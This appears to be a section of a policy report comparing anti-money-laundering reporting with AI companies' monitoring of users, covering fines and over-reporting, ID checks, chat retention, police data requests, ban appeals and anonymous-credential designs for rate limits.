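A bank reports even innocent-looking transactions if the fine it expects for not reporting one, *β*₀*I*₀*F*, is greater than the cost of filing a report, *c*. Here *β*₀ is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering, *I*₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering without a report, and *F* is the fine.

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 transactions are laundering, and its signal is right for 90% of the laundering transactions and 90% of the legal ones. The signal flags 10,800 transactions, of which 900 are laundering and 9,900 are legal. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, one report in 12 is right.

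Suppose it costs $5 to examine a transaction and $100 to file a report, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. Examining every transaction and reporting the 10,800 flagged ones costs the bank $1.58 million and avoids about 90 fines, so it is worthwhile if each fine exceeds about $17,600. Reporting the other 89,200 would cost another $8.92 million and avoid only ten more fines, so the bank would do that only if each fine exceeded $892,000.

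With a larger fine than that, the bank reports everything, and only one report in 100 is right. An investigator with time to check 1,200 reports would then find 12 cases of laundering instead of 100. Takáts concludes that governments should consider lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks take into account how each report dilutes the others. (In the full model, the government also chooses how hard to investigate.)

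Takáts's US data loosely fits the model. Fines rose sharply from the late 1990s. The number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) banks filed annually grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But investigators may also have had other priorities after September 2001, and a few years of national totals are not enough to distinguish that explanation from the model's.

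In Italy, by contrast, banks reported more suspicious transactions after an inspection, and the increase included reports that were useful to investigators (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions*, 2024). An earlier version of the study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), compared inspected banks with uninspected ones in 2012–2013 and found that the increase came from inspections that led to action against the bank.

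Both results can be right. In Takáts's model, pressure improves reporting until the fine gets too high, and Italian banks may not have reached that point. Besides fining banks, the Italian authorities also sent warning letters and demanded specific improvements, which may have taught banks to recognise laundering.

Excess reports also make it harder for a team to find new cases in the database, but they matter less to an investigator who already has a suspect's name and can search for it. This may be why investigators praise the database while banks complain that nobody reads their reports.

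### Closing the accounts of whole groups

A bank can also avoid the risk of missing a launderer by refusing customers who seem risky. *Testimony of Greg Baer* reports that banks were leaving regions and types of business that regulators considered high-risk, because compliance cost too much and mistakes had severe consequences.

Most of the customers who lose their accounts this way have probably done nothing wrong. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey had about 2.36 million "high risk" customers. A median of roughly 6% were the subject of a suspicious activity report (SAR), and only 0.3% were the subject of a police inquiry. If the banks had closed every high-risk customer's account, they would have removed more than 300 customers for each one that police asked about.

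Closing an account can make financial sense for a bank even when the customer is innocent. If the account earns $200 a year and costs $300 a year to monitor, the bank loses money by keeping it. Fines for missed cases add to the incentive to close accounts, because no one fines the bank for turning an honest business away.

Secrecy makes an account closure harder to challenge. Banks must not reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists, so a cautious bank may explain nothing. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that banks may tell customers that a closure could relate to suspected fraud and discuss the underlying transactions with them. This statement didn't change the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

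### US reforms in 2025 and 2026

The largest proposed reform would change how regulators judge a bank's work. In April 2026, FinCEN and three other agencies proposed that banks focus on higher-risk customers and activities, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, which could reduce the pressure to file useless reports. These were still proposals in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether they would improve supervision or just weaken it.

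The Treasury is also considering raising the reporting thresholds and taking into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). GAO cites a FinCEN analysis which found that if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports and 21% fewer SARs.

The IRS argues that the current cash threshold still helps. The median amounts on the cash reports used in its investigations were $12,000 to $12,543, so a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated more than half of those reports. But only about 1% of its investigations begin with a cash report, so with a higher threshold the IRS might lose evidence more often than it would lose entire cases.

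A US rule sets a lower reporting threshold along parts of the border with Mexico, where money-transfer businesses must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 1, 2027. In September 2026, FinCEN dropped the rule in some counties and limited it to particular postal codes in others. A launderer could presumably avoid the lower threshold by using a business outside the covered areas.

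Other changes reduce what the government collects. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners, largely confirming an interim rule from March 2025. In November, it withdrew a six-year-old plan to record many smaller international transfers, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

A rule that FinCEN proposed on November 17 would still require banks to identify the owners of business customers, but not to repeat the check every time the same company opens another account (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN already lets banks skip the repeat checks under a temporary exception. The public can comment until 60 days after official publication, so the rule is very unlikely to become final before 2027.

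FinCEN still imposes large fines. By Takáts's count, it imposed $35 million in fines over suspicious activity reports in 2004. In fiscal year 2025, its fines for all violations of the Bank Secrecy Act came to over $1.3 billion. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty so far against a stockbroking firm under the Act.

### What carries over to AI companies

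Ansari treats financial monitoring as one of three existing systems from which AI governance can learn, along with drug side-effect monitoring and aviation safety reporting. The most useful lesson may be about sharing information between companies. US law lets registered financial institutions share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 have registered, but filers mentioned such sharing in only about 65,000 (1.4%) of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025. So legal permission alone may not lead AI companies to share much about the people they ban.

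The government's requests to banks might be easier to copy. An agency with good evidence against a suspect could ask every large AI company whether that person has an account, and the companies wouldn't need to hand over anyone else's records. This would work only if accounts were in real names. A suspect could still escape notice by opening an account in a shell company's name, so an AI company that verifies organisations also needs to know who owns them.

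A fixed reporting threshold would be less useful for AI than for cash. Distillers could split their requests between accounts, as Moonshot did, and a single dangerous question would fall far below any sensible limit. The threshold would also go out of date quickly, judging by how fast Anthropic has raised its rate limits. The cash threshold is still low enough to be useful to the IRS. A vaguer duty to report suspicious use would be harder to evade, but honest users would be less sure what might get them reported.

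If governments fined AI companies for every dangerous user they missed, over-reporting could be worse than in banking, because software can write a report for almost nothing. Suppose a report in the earlier example costs 10 cents instead of $100. Examining transactions is then worthwhile for the bank only if the fine exceeds about $5,600, but reporting everything is worthwhile at any fine above $892. Any fine high enough to make the bank examine its transactions would therefore also make it report all of them. If the bank also had to pay a $1 fee per report, any fine between about $5,700 and $9,800 would make it examine its transactions without reporting all of them.

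An AI company that was fined for each missed case might report every biologist who asked about a virus, or stop serving biologists. The proposed US approach to banks, in which supervisors look for serious failures in the whole monitoring system, seems safer than such fines. Inspectors could test an AI company's monitoring with planted misuse and check how many of its reports concern harmless users.

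A conversation can also reveal much more about a user than a payment does. A payment record shows an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient. It is evidence that something happened, and it can lead police to another suspect. A conversation may show only that the user was curious, yet it may include their illness, marriage or political views along with the question that triggered the report. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring the training of a model.

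But that extra detail could make reports more useful. Takáts's model assumes that a bank can't fit everything it knows into a short report, so investigators have to rely on the fact that it filed one. An AI company could attach the whole conversation, and an investigator could often tell within minutes if the user was just writing a novel. The police would waste less time on false reports, but they would have to read an innocent person's private conversation to find out that a report was false.

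## What identity checks and stored logs cost users

An AI company that checks a user's passport and stores their conversations knows who they are and what they asked. Nearly all users are honest, so these records mostly harm honest users. Hackers can steal the records, courts and police can demand them, and a buyer can acquire them if the company fails. Some people avoid asking sensitive questions as a result, and others lose access because an identity check wrongly rejects them.

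### Passports, selfies and face measurements

In June 2026, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to cover ID checks for some users. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a check can involve an ID document, a selfie and a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. Users can replace a stolen password in a minute and a stolen passport in a few weeks, but they can't replace their face if the template is stolen.

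Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images that its contractor Persona holds, doesn't train models on them and shares them only where the law requires it. Persona may use the data to provide the checks and to improve its own fraud prevention, and must delete it within time limits that Anthropic sets. Anthropic's help page doesn't give those limits in days.

When companies use a specialist, fewer of them hold a copy of each passport, but a break-in at the specialist can expose many companies' customers at once. In a similar case, the chat service Discord announced in October 2025 that hackers had reached a customer-support contractor's data and might have stolen photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent in the documents to appeal a decision about their age. An appeals process that asks for ID therefore needs as much protection as the original check.

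In February 2026, security researchers reported finding Persona's code openly accessible on a server. They did not find a collection of users' passports. The code described checks beyond matching a face to a document, such as comparing people with watchlists and searching for bad press about them. Persona sells different checks to different clients, so the code doesn't show which ones Persona runs for Anthropic.

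A company can greatly reduce the risk of documents being stolen by deleting them quickly. Suppose hackers have a 1% chance each year of stealing everything a verification firm holds. A passport stored for three years has about a 3% chance of being stolen, while one stored for 30 days has about a 0.08% chance. Deleting it after 30 days lowers the risk about as much as making a theft 36 times less likely.

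Deleting identity documents quickly makes bans harder to enforce, because a company can't recognise a returning user if it has kept nothing to compare with the document they submit. But it only needs to recognise people it has banned, so it can delete everyone else's documents.

### How long companies keep conversations

Retention periods depend on the product and on how the company's software classifies the conversation. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for Claude's consumer plans, OpenAI's guide for API customers, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) for Anthropic's business customers.

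| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude chat used for training with the user's permission | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| Claude chat flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Safety score for a flagged Claude chat | Up to 7 years |
| Business use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 30 days |
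| OpenAI API abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |

Both companies can keep data beyond any of these periods if the law requires it or if they need it to deal with abuse.

The 30-day period for a deleted Claude chat starts when the user deletes it, so somebody who never deletes anything may have years of conversations on Anthropic's servers. Under an older policy, *How long do you store personal data*, Anthropic promised to delete consumer conversations automatically within 90 days. The current policy gives users more control but less protection to people who never think about deletion.

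Anthropic can keep safety scores five years longer than the chats. If it used a score against a user in the sixth year, the chat would probably be gone, and neither side could check whether the score was fair.

Some storage is necessary to detect misuse that develops slowly. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave Axios the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its 30-day requirement, which it expected to be unpopular with business customers. But if a harmful project takes 60 days, a company that keeps records for 30 days never has more than half of the project on file at once, unless it has already flagged the earlier part.

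OpenAI offers some business customers zero data retention, which means it stores no prompts or answers after processing a request. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an attempt to combine this with monitoring over time. The conversations stay on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any alert. OpenAI's staff can't read the text that triggered it.

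The customer can investigate the alert and choose to share the text with OpenAI. This works well if the customer is a hospital with one dishonest employee, but a customer that is itself misusing the model has no reason to cooperate. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to end a customer's zero retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings. Anthropic has promised a similar arrangement in which customers store the 30 days of data themselves.

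These protections are for organisations. OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't cover people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, who probably ask most of the questions about their health, marriages and debts.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its stored chats became one of its most valuable assets. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The buyer would get the chats, users' network addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users for safety purposes.

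Users had some reason to think their chats wouldn't be sold. The company stated in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information for money. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the chatbot also described itself to users as a "safe, confidential space". But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. The office asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor in November.

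Character.AI's first contract to sell user chats, for $10 million, depended on a court order allowing the transfer without further user consent (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, mainly because the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy, users couldn't delete their data before the transfer, and nothing stopped the buyer from reselling the data (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

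The auction raised the price and added at least one protection. The company Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.AI says this isn't a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running and existing users will keep their characters and chats, which many users probably want. The terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, but a 15-year-old who signed up with a false date of birth may well count as an adult. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

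The price also gives a rough idea of how little this kind of data can cost. The $32 million works out to about $1.70 for each of about 19 million adult US accounts, and that includes the brand, the apps and the AI models.

Other AI companies have similar archives, and many startups are losing money. TechSpot expects bankruptcy law to treat the archives as property unless courts or regulators decide otherwise. Short retention periods would limit the damage from a sale, because a company that deletes chats after 30 days can sell only the last month of them.

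### What police and courts can get

US police usually need a warrant to search someone's home, and a judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Police can often get records from a company with a subpoena, which requires much less. Under a rule called the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

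The doctrine grew partly out of the bank rules in the previous section. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping and reporting requirements. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents investigating an illegal whiskey business had subpoenaed a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court ruled he had no constitutional right to keep them private, because they were the banks' records of information he had chosen to share.

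*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that they needed one, because the records revealed so much about his life and people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. It called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

Conversations with an AI model resemble phone locations in how much they reveal, and they resemble emails, for which a federal appeals court required a warrant in 2010. But an email company only carries messages to other people, while an AI company receives the user's questions itself and may store and check them for its own purposes. That is closer to a customer's dealings with a bank. Identity check results, payment details and request times are even more like bank records, so they probably have the weakest protection.

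A company's warnings that it monitors users could also count against those users in court. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about the case weren't protected as confidential communications with a lawyer. One of the judge's reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data. The ruling wasn't about search warrants, but a court could use similar reasoning in a case about them.

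OpenAI's rules protect users more than *Miller* does. OpenAI (2025) requires US police to have at least a subpoena or court order to get account details, and a warrant to get the text of conversations, except in emergencies. This protection is useful, but a company can change its policy much more easily than a court can change a constitutional right.

Police have started to ask more often. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and two earlier reports by OpenAI.

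| Half-year | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold, from 71 to 794, but is still tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data for 83% of requests for conversations, 65% of requests for account details and one of the ten emergency requests. In the same period, Anthropic received only two requests for conversations, 20 for other data and seven preservation requests. Preservation requests ask a company to keep data while the police get the necessary legal papers, so a short retention period doesn't always help a suspect.

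Lawsuits between other parties can also force a company to keep users' conversations. In May 2025, the judge in a US copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. According to a summary by the software vendor Proqtor, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API use, but not its Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention. The judge narrowed the order in late September. For about four months, OpenAI therefore kept conversations that millions of people had deleted from their accounts.

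In January 2026, a higher judge in the same case upheld an order for OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing a name protects a user less if they typed their employer, town and illness into the chat. People can also seek an opponent's chats in an ordinary civil case, such as a divorce. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing anything in such cases, where notice is legally possible and appropriate.

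### Questions people stop asking

Users who know about these records may avoid sensitive subjects even if nobody reads what they write. The best-known evidence is Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which examined how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013. That month, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US government.

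Penney took the subjects from a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media. The data covered 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014. The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend before an event and another after it. In its usual form the equation is

*Y*_t = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D*_t + *β*₃(*t* − *T*)*D*_t + *ε*_t

where *Y*_t is the number of views in month *t*, *T* is June 2013, and *D*_t is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The immediate change is *β*₂, and *β*₃ is the change in the trend. Penney found an immediate fall of nearly 30%. Views had been rising before June 2013 and then went into a long decline, so the effect didn't seem to wear off within the period.

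The study has only 17 months of data before the disclosures and 15 after, and views of these articles jump whenever there is a war or an attack. If a conflict raised the numbers shortly before June 2013, some of the later fall was a return to normal. To address this, Penney removed an outlier and compared the results with other groups of articles, which didn't show the same pattern. But nobody can tell from total page views who stopped reading or why. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government, which makes Penney's explanation more believable.

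The effect on chatbot users could be larger because, unlike most Wikipedia readers, they often log in and explain why they want to know something. It could also be smaller, because people have kept talking to chatbots about very private matters despite years of privacy news. Character.AI's users spend an average of two hours a day on the service, according to the filing that Smalley describes.

OpenAI could study this with data it already has. The 2025 preservation order covered some ChatGPT plans and exempted others, so researchers could compare how the share of questions about topics such as health or drugs changed in each group. Economists used the same method to study the pseudoephedrine laws. The comparison would be imperfect because people use work accounts differently and many never heard about the order, but it would measure behaviour directly instead of relying on surveys.

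Self-censorship is hard to separate from deterrence, because a warning that deters criminals also reaches everyone else. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million users and 1,000 bad actors, suppose a warning deters half of the bad actors and leads one in a hundred innocent users to drop one useful question. The warning would prevent 500 attempts at serious harm, but users would also drop about a million useful questions. That might be worthwhile if most of the questions were trivial and the 500 people were dangerous. It looks much worse if the questions were about overdoses or violent partners, or if the 500 people switched to an open-weight model.

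### Bans after showing a Russian passport

In October 2026, several Claude users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who had paid for a subscription two days before the ban. Anthropic's list of supported countries includes New Zealand but not Russia. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. One user appealed without getting the account back, but could still export the chats.

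Anthropic hadn't commented on the complaints when Meduza published its article. Anthropic's published policy restricts where people can use Claude and doesn't mention citizenship. The company says it may ban users after a check for reasons that include creating an account from an unsupported location, repeatedly breaking its rules and being under 18. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans.

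Anthropic's system may treat a Russian passport as evidence that the user lives in Russia, which would be right for most Russian passport holders but wrong for the people who complained. Or Anthropic may have asked these users for ID because it already suspected them of something, and would have banned many of them whatever passport they showed. A user in Georgia published a message, said to be from Anthropic, which stated that the company's systems had found many signals of rule-breaking and that staff had reviewed them, but didn't name the rule. Some users with Chinese passports have passed the check, although China isn't a supported country either, so Anthropic doesn't seem to simply ban everyone with a passport from an unsupported country.

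Anthropic could largely settle whether having a Russian passport leads to bans by comparing users who live in supported countries and were asked for ID for the same reason. If it banned a much larger share of those with Russian passports, the passport itself would be the likely cause. Anthropic could also tell banned users which rule they broke, at least when the answer wouldn't help anyone evade detection. Someone banned because of their location could then send a visa or rental contract to show where they live.

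Other people can't complete a check at all. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, though many of them have no internet access either. Anthropic doesn't accept student cards or temporary paper documents, so someone who has lost their wallet may fail a check until their new licence arrives. They can try another government document or contact Anthropic through a form.

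### How often companies reverse a ban

In late November 2026, Google disabled the account of Noah Dunnagan, a programmer, saying a bot had created it or used it alongside other accounts. Dunnagan complained on X and the post spread. Google soon restored the account and called the ban a mistake, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Dunnagan suspected that using Google's AI coding tool had caused the ban, but Google said none of its AI products were involved.

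Google then expanded a check that lets suspended users verify themselves by text message. This is much less demanding than showing a passport and quicker than waiting for support staff, but it does little to stop fraud because phone verifications are cheap to buy. Google may be right to accept that weakness when restoring suspended accounts, since a fraudster can buy a new account anyway, while an honest user may have years of email in the old one.

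Anthropic publishes figures on its bans and appeals. The latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
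| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or become more willing to admit them. The new ID-check policy can't explain much of the change, because it took effect on July 8, after the period ended.

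At least 42,000 bans were wrong, assuming Anthropic was right to overturn them. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and many of the accounts must have belonged to resellers, distillers and bots. Still, some innocent people give up, and reviewers presumably reject some valid appeals.

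Carefully reviewing 398,000 appeals, at ten minutes each, would also keep about 80 people busy full time for six months. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says replies are taking longer than normal. Banned users can usually export their data while they wait, but Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals, argues that everyone should get a real review and a real reason, and that public pressure is a poor substitute. Dunnagan's case supports that last point, since few people with a disabled account can get a company's attention on X.

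### What users gain from checks

Identity checks can make enforcement fairer. Without them, a company may have to guess whether an account belongs to a real person or to one of a hundred bots sharing that person's network address. According to SC Media, an Anthropic spokesperson said the new ID policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and let them appeal instead of losing the account. For a person who depends on Claude for work, a five-minute passport check is much better than a ban. But it also means that somebody who has done nothing wrong must give a company their passport and a scan of their face to keep a service they have paid for.

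Identity checks can also replace restrictions that apply to everyone. If Anthropic couldn't vet security researchers and biologists, it would have to either refuse their more dangerous questions or answer them for anyone.

Identity checks help with appeals and vetted access mostly when they cover people who have been flagged or who want something unusual. If a company checks 1% of its users this way, it gets most of that benefit, and hackers can steal only those users' documents. Checking everyone would expose a hundred times as many people. It would help mainly with enforcing bans and tracing users, and a determined attacker can still evade both by renting somebody else's identity.

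Records can also help victims of crime. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI made about 160 such reports for every government request for user data it received. Most of Anthropic's reports came from software that compares uploaded images with known abuse images, which is far more precise than judging the intent behind a question. The number of reports doesn't show how many children they helped, but investigators can do much more with a report that leads to a real person.

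A verified name can also help when a company sees signs of planned violence. Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the attacker's account without telling the police. An identity check would have made a warning easier to act on, but OpenAI would still have had to decide to give one. The same check might deter someone who wants advice on leaving a violent partner but fears creating a record. An AI company could reasonably require ID before giving someone access to its strongest cybersecurity tools and still let that person ask for help anonymously.

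## Enforcing limits without identifying the user

To enforce a quota, a company needs to know that whoever sent a request has some allowance left, but it doesn't need to know who that is. Anonymous credentials are cryptographic tokens that prove someone has a right, such as a remaining allowance, without revealing who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum described the idea in 1985.

### Signing a token without seeing it

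Suppose an AI company checks Alice's passport and allows her 100 requests a day. Her device generates 100 long random numbers, disguises them and sends them to the company. The company signs the disguised numbers and records that Alice has received her 100 signatures for the day. Her device then removes the disguise, which leaves valid signatures on numbers the company has never seen. When Alice asks a question, her device attaches one number and its signature instead of logging in. The company checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before.

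This example uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The company signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. To disguise her number, 5, Alice picks 2 at random, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The company signs it by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28. Alice divides 28 by 2 to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5.

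The company sees 7 and 28 when it signs, and later receives 5 and 14. It can't match the two pairs, because any other valid token would fit 7 and 28 equally well with a different disguise. Real systems use numbers about 600 digits long so that nobody can work out the company's secret power.

Privacy Pass, an internet standard, uses tokens like these, which are the simplest kind of anonymous credential. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), it began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from repeated CAPTCHAs. Apple now uses Privacy Pass at scale for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone proves that it is a genuine Apple device, then gets batches of single-use tokens.

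The tokens hide Alice only if nothing else identifies her. Her network address could, so these services also send requests through relays. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, examined the relay in Google's similar service, Private AI Compute. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the firm found timing could "unmask" users under certain conditions, though Google considered the risk low. A dishonest issuer could also sign each person's tokens with a different key and use it to recognise that person later, so users need a way to check that everyone gets the same key.

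### One credential for many requests

With single-use tokens, the company has to sign a new one for every request. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) is a draft standard for a credential, called ARC, that Alice could get once and use a fixed number of times.

For each request, Alice's device picks an unused number from 0 to 99 and combines it with a secret in the credential and a label for the service to produce a tag. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the company that the tag is correct without revealing the secret. Her 101st request would have to reuse a number, which would repeat a tag, so the company would refuse it. The same organisation has to issue and check the credentials, which would suit an AI company.

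But on July 22, 2026, the working group responsible for Yun and colleagues' draft stopped work on it because the group hadn't found an attractive version that would protect users' privacy against quantum computers. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains that a powerful quantum computer could use each tag to work out the sum of Alice's secret and the request number. If her secret were 5,000,000, requests 3 and 17 would give 5,000,003 and 5,000,017. Real secrets are so large that two sums this close would almost certainly belong to the same person.

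Somebody could therefore store the tags now and link Alice's conversations years later. Patton thinks such computers could arrive as early as 2029. Anyone with one could forge ordinary Privacy Pass tokens but couldn't link tokens to the people who received them. One possible fix for ARC needs more computation as the number of uses per credential rises, so it would suit Anthropic's Start tier poorly, since that tier allows 5.76 million requests a day.

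*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a second design, ACT, which can handle quotas measured in money. Alice holds a token with a hidden balance. If she has 100 credits and spends 30, the company sees the 30 and a proof that she had enough. It then issues a new token for the remaining 70 without learning that number. API credits are one of the intended uses. ACT doesn't share ARC's quantum weakness, but it is still a draft.

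Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), by the internet infrastructure company, gives measurements from which one can work out the cost of 1,000 requests, including issuing the tokens or credentials:

| Design | Server time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens, as in the example above | 2.7 seconds | 812 KB |
| Faster single-use tokens that only the issuer can check | 0.16 seconds | 160 KB |
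| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 289 KB |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2 MB |

Even ACT takes less than 2 milliseconds of server time per request, which adds very little to the roughly 3 cents that an AI answer costs. The cost of the cryptography is therefore not a good reason for an AI company to reject these designs.

### How cheating can reveal a secret

ARC refuses a request that exceeds the limit. A *rate-limiting nullifier* can also expose the person who sent the request. It works because two points determine a straight line, while one point doesn't.

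Suppose Alice's secret is 7, and her first ticket, which is good for one request, has the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The text of her request determines *x*. If *x* is 1, she has to reveal the point (1, 10). That point alone doesn't reveal her secret, because it also fits a secret of 6 with a slope of 4, or a secret of 2 with a slope of 8.

If Alice uses the same ticket for a different request with *x* = 2, she also reveals (2, 13). Anyone can now calculate the slope, (13 − 10)/(2 − 1) = 3, and then the secret, 10 − 3 × 1 = 7.

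An honest user takes a new ticket, which has a new slope but the same secret. If the slope is 5, the second request reveals (2, 17) instead. Anyone who assumed that both points were on one line would calculate the wrong secret, 3. Each request therefore carries a nullifier to show which points share a line. The nullifier is a scrambled version of the slope, so it is the same whenever someone reuses a ticket. A zero-knowledge proof stops Alice from making up a point.

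A single AI company could just refuse a nullifier it had seen before. Exposing the secret is more useful when many servers accept the same tickets and can't compare records quickly enough to stop a second use.

### Anonymous credits for AI

*ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, 2026) proposes applying this method to AI services. A user would pay a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The user could then send requests that the AI company can't connect to the deposit or to each other.

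The price of an answer depends on its length, so each request first reserves a maximum price and the company later refunds the difference. The user proves that

(*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*

where *i* is the ticket number, starting from 0, *C* is the maximum price, *D* is the deposit and *R* is the total of refunds so far. With a $100 deposit and a $1 maximum, a user can send 100 requests before getting any refunds. If each answer really costs 20 cents, the refunds stretch the deposit to 496 requests.

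If a user spends the same ticket on two requests, anyone who calculates the user's secret can claim the deposit. This also discourages users from lending their secret, since the borrower could take the deposit. But it doesn't stop them from passing on other people's requests, as resellers already do.

Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, the policy stake, which the company can destroy if a user's request breaks its rules, such as by asking how to build a weapon. The company can't keep the stake, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. It has to record each penalty publicly, which would let outsiders see how often it punishes users.

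Requiring a stake, a deposit that users lose if they are banned, could make bans expensive without identity checks. If the stake were $100, the attacker in the cost model who needs 200 answers and gets caught on 5% of them would lose about ten stakes, or $1,000. But honest users would need $100 to spare, and some would lose it to mistaken bans. To appeal, they might have to reveal which question was theirs.

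Crapis and Buterin also don't explain how the contract would find the deposit of a user who broke the rules. The company sends the contract the nullifier from the offending request, and the contract destroys that user's stake. But the nullifier is supposed to hide which deposit the request came from.

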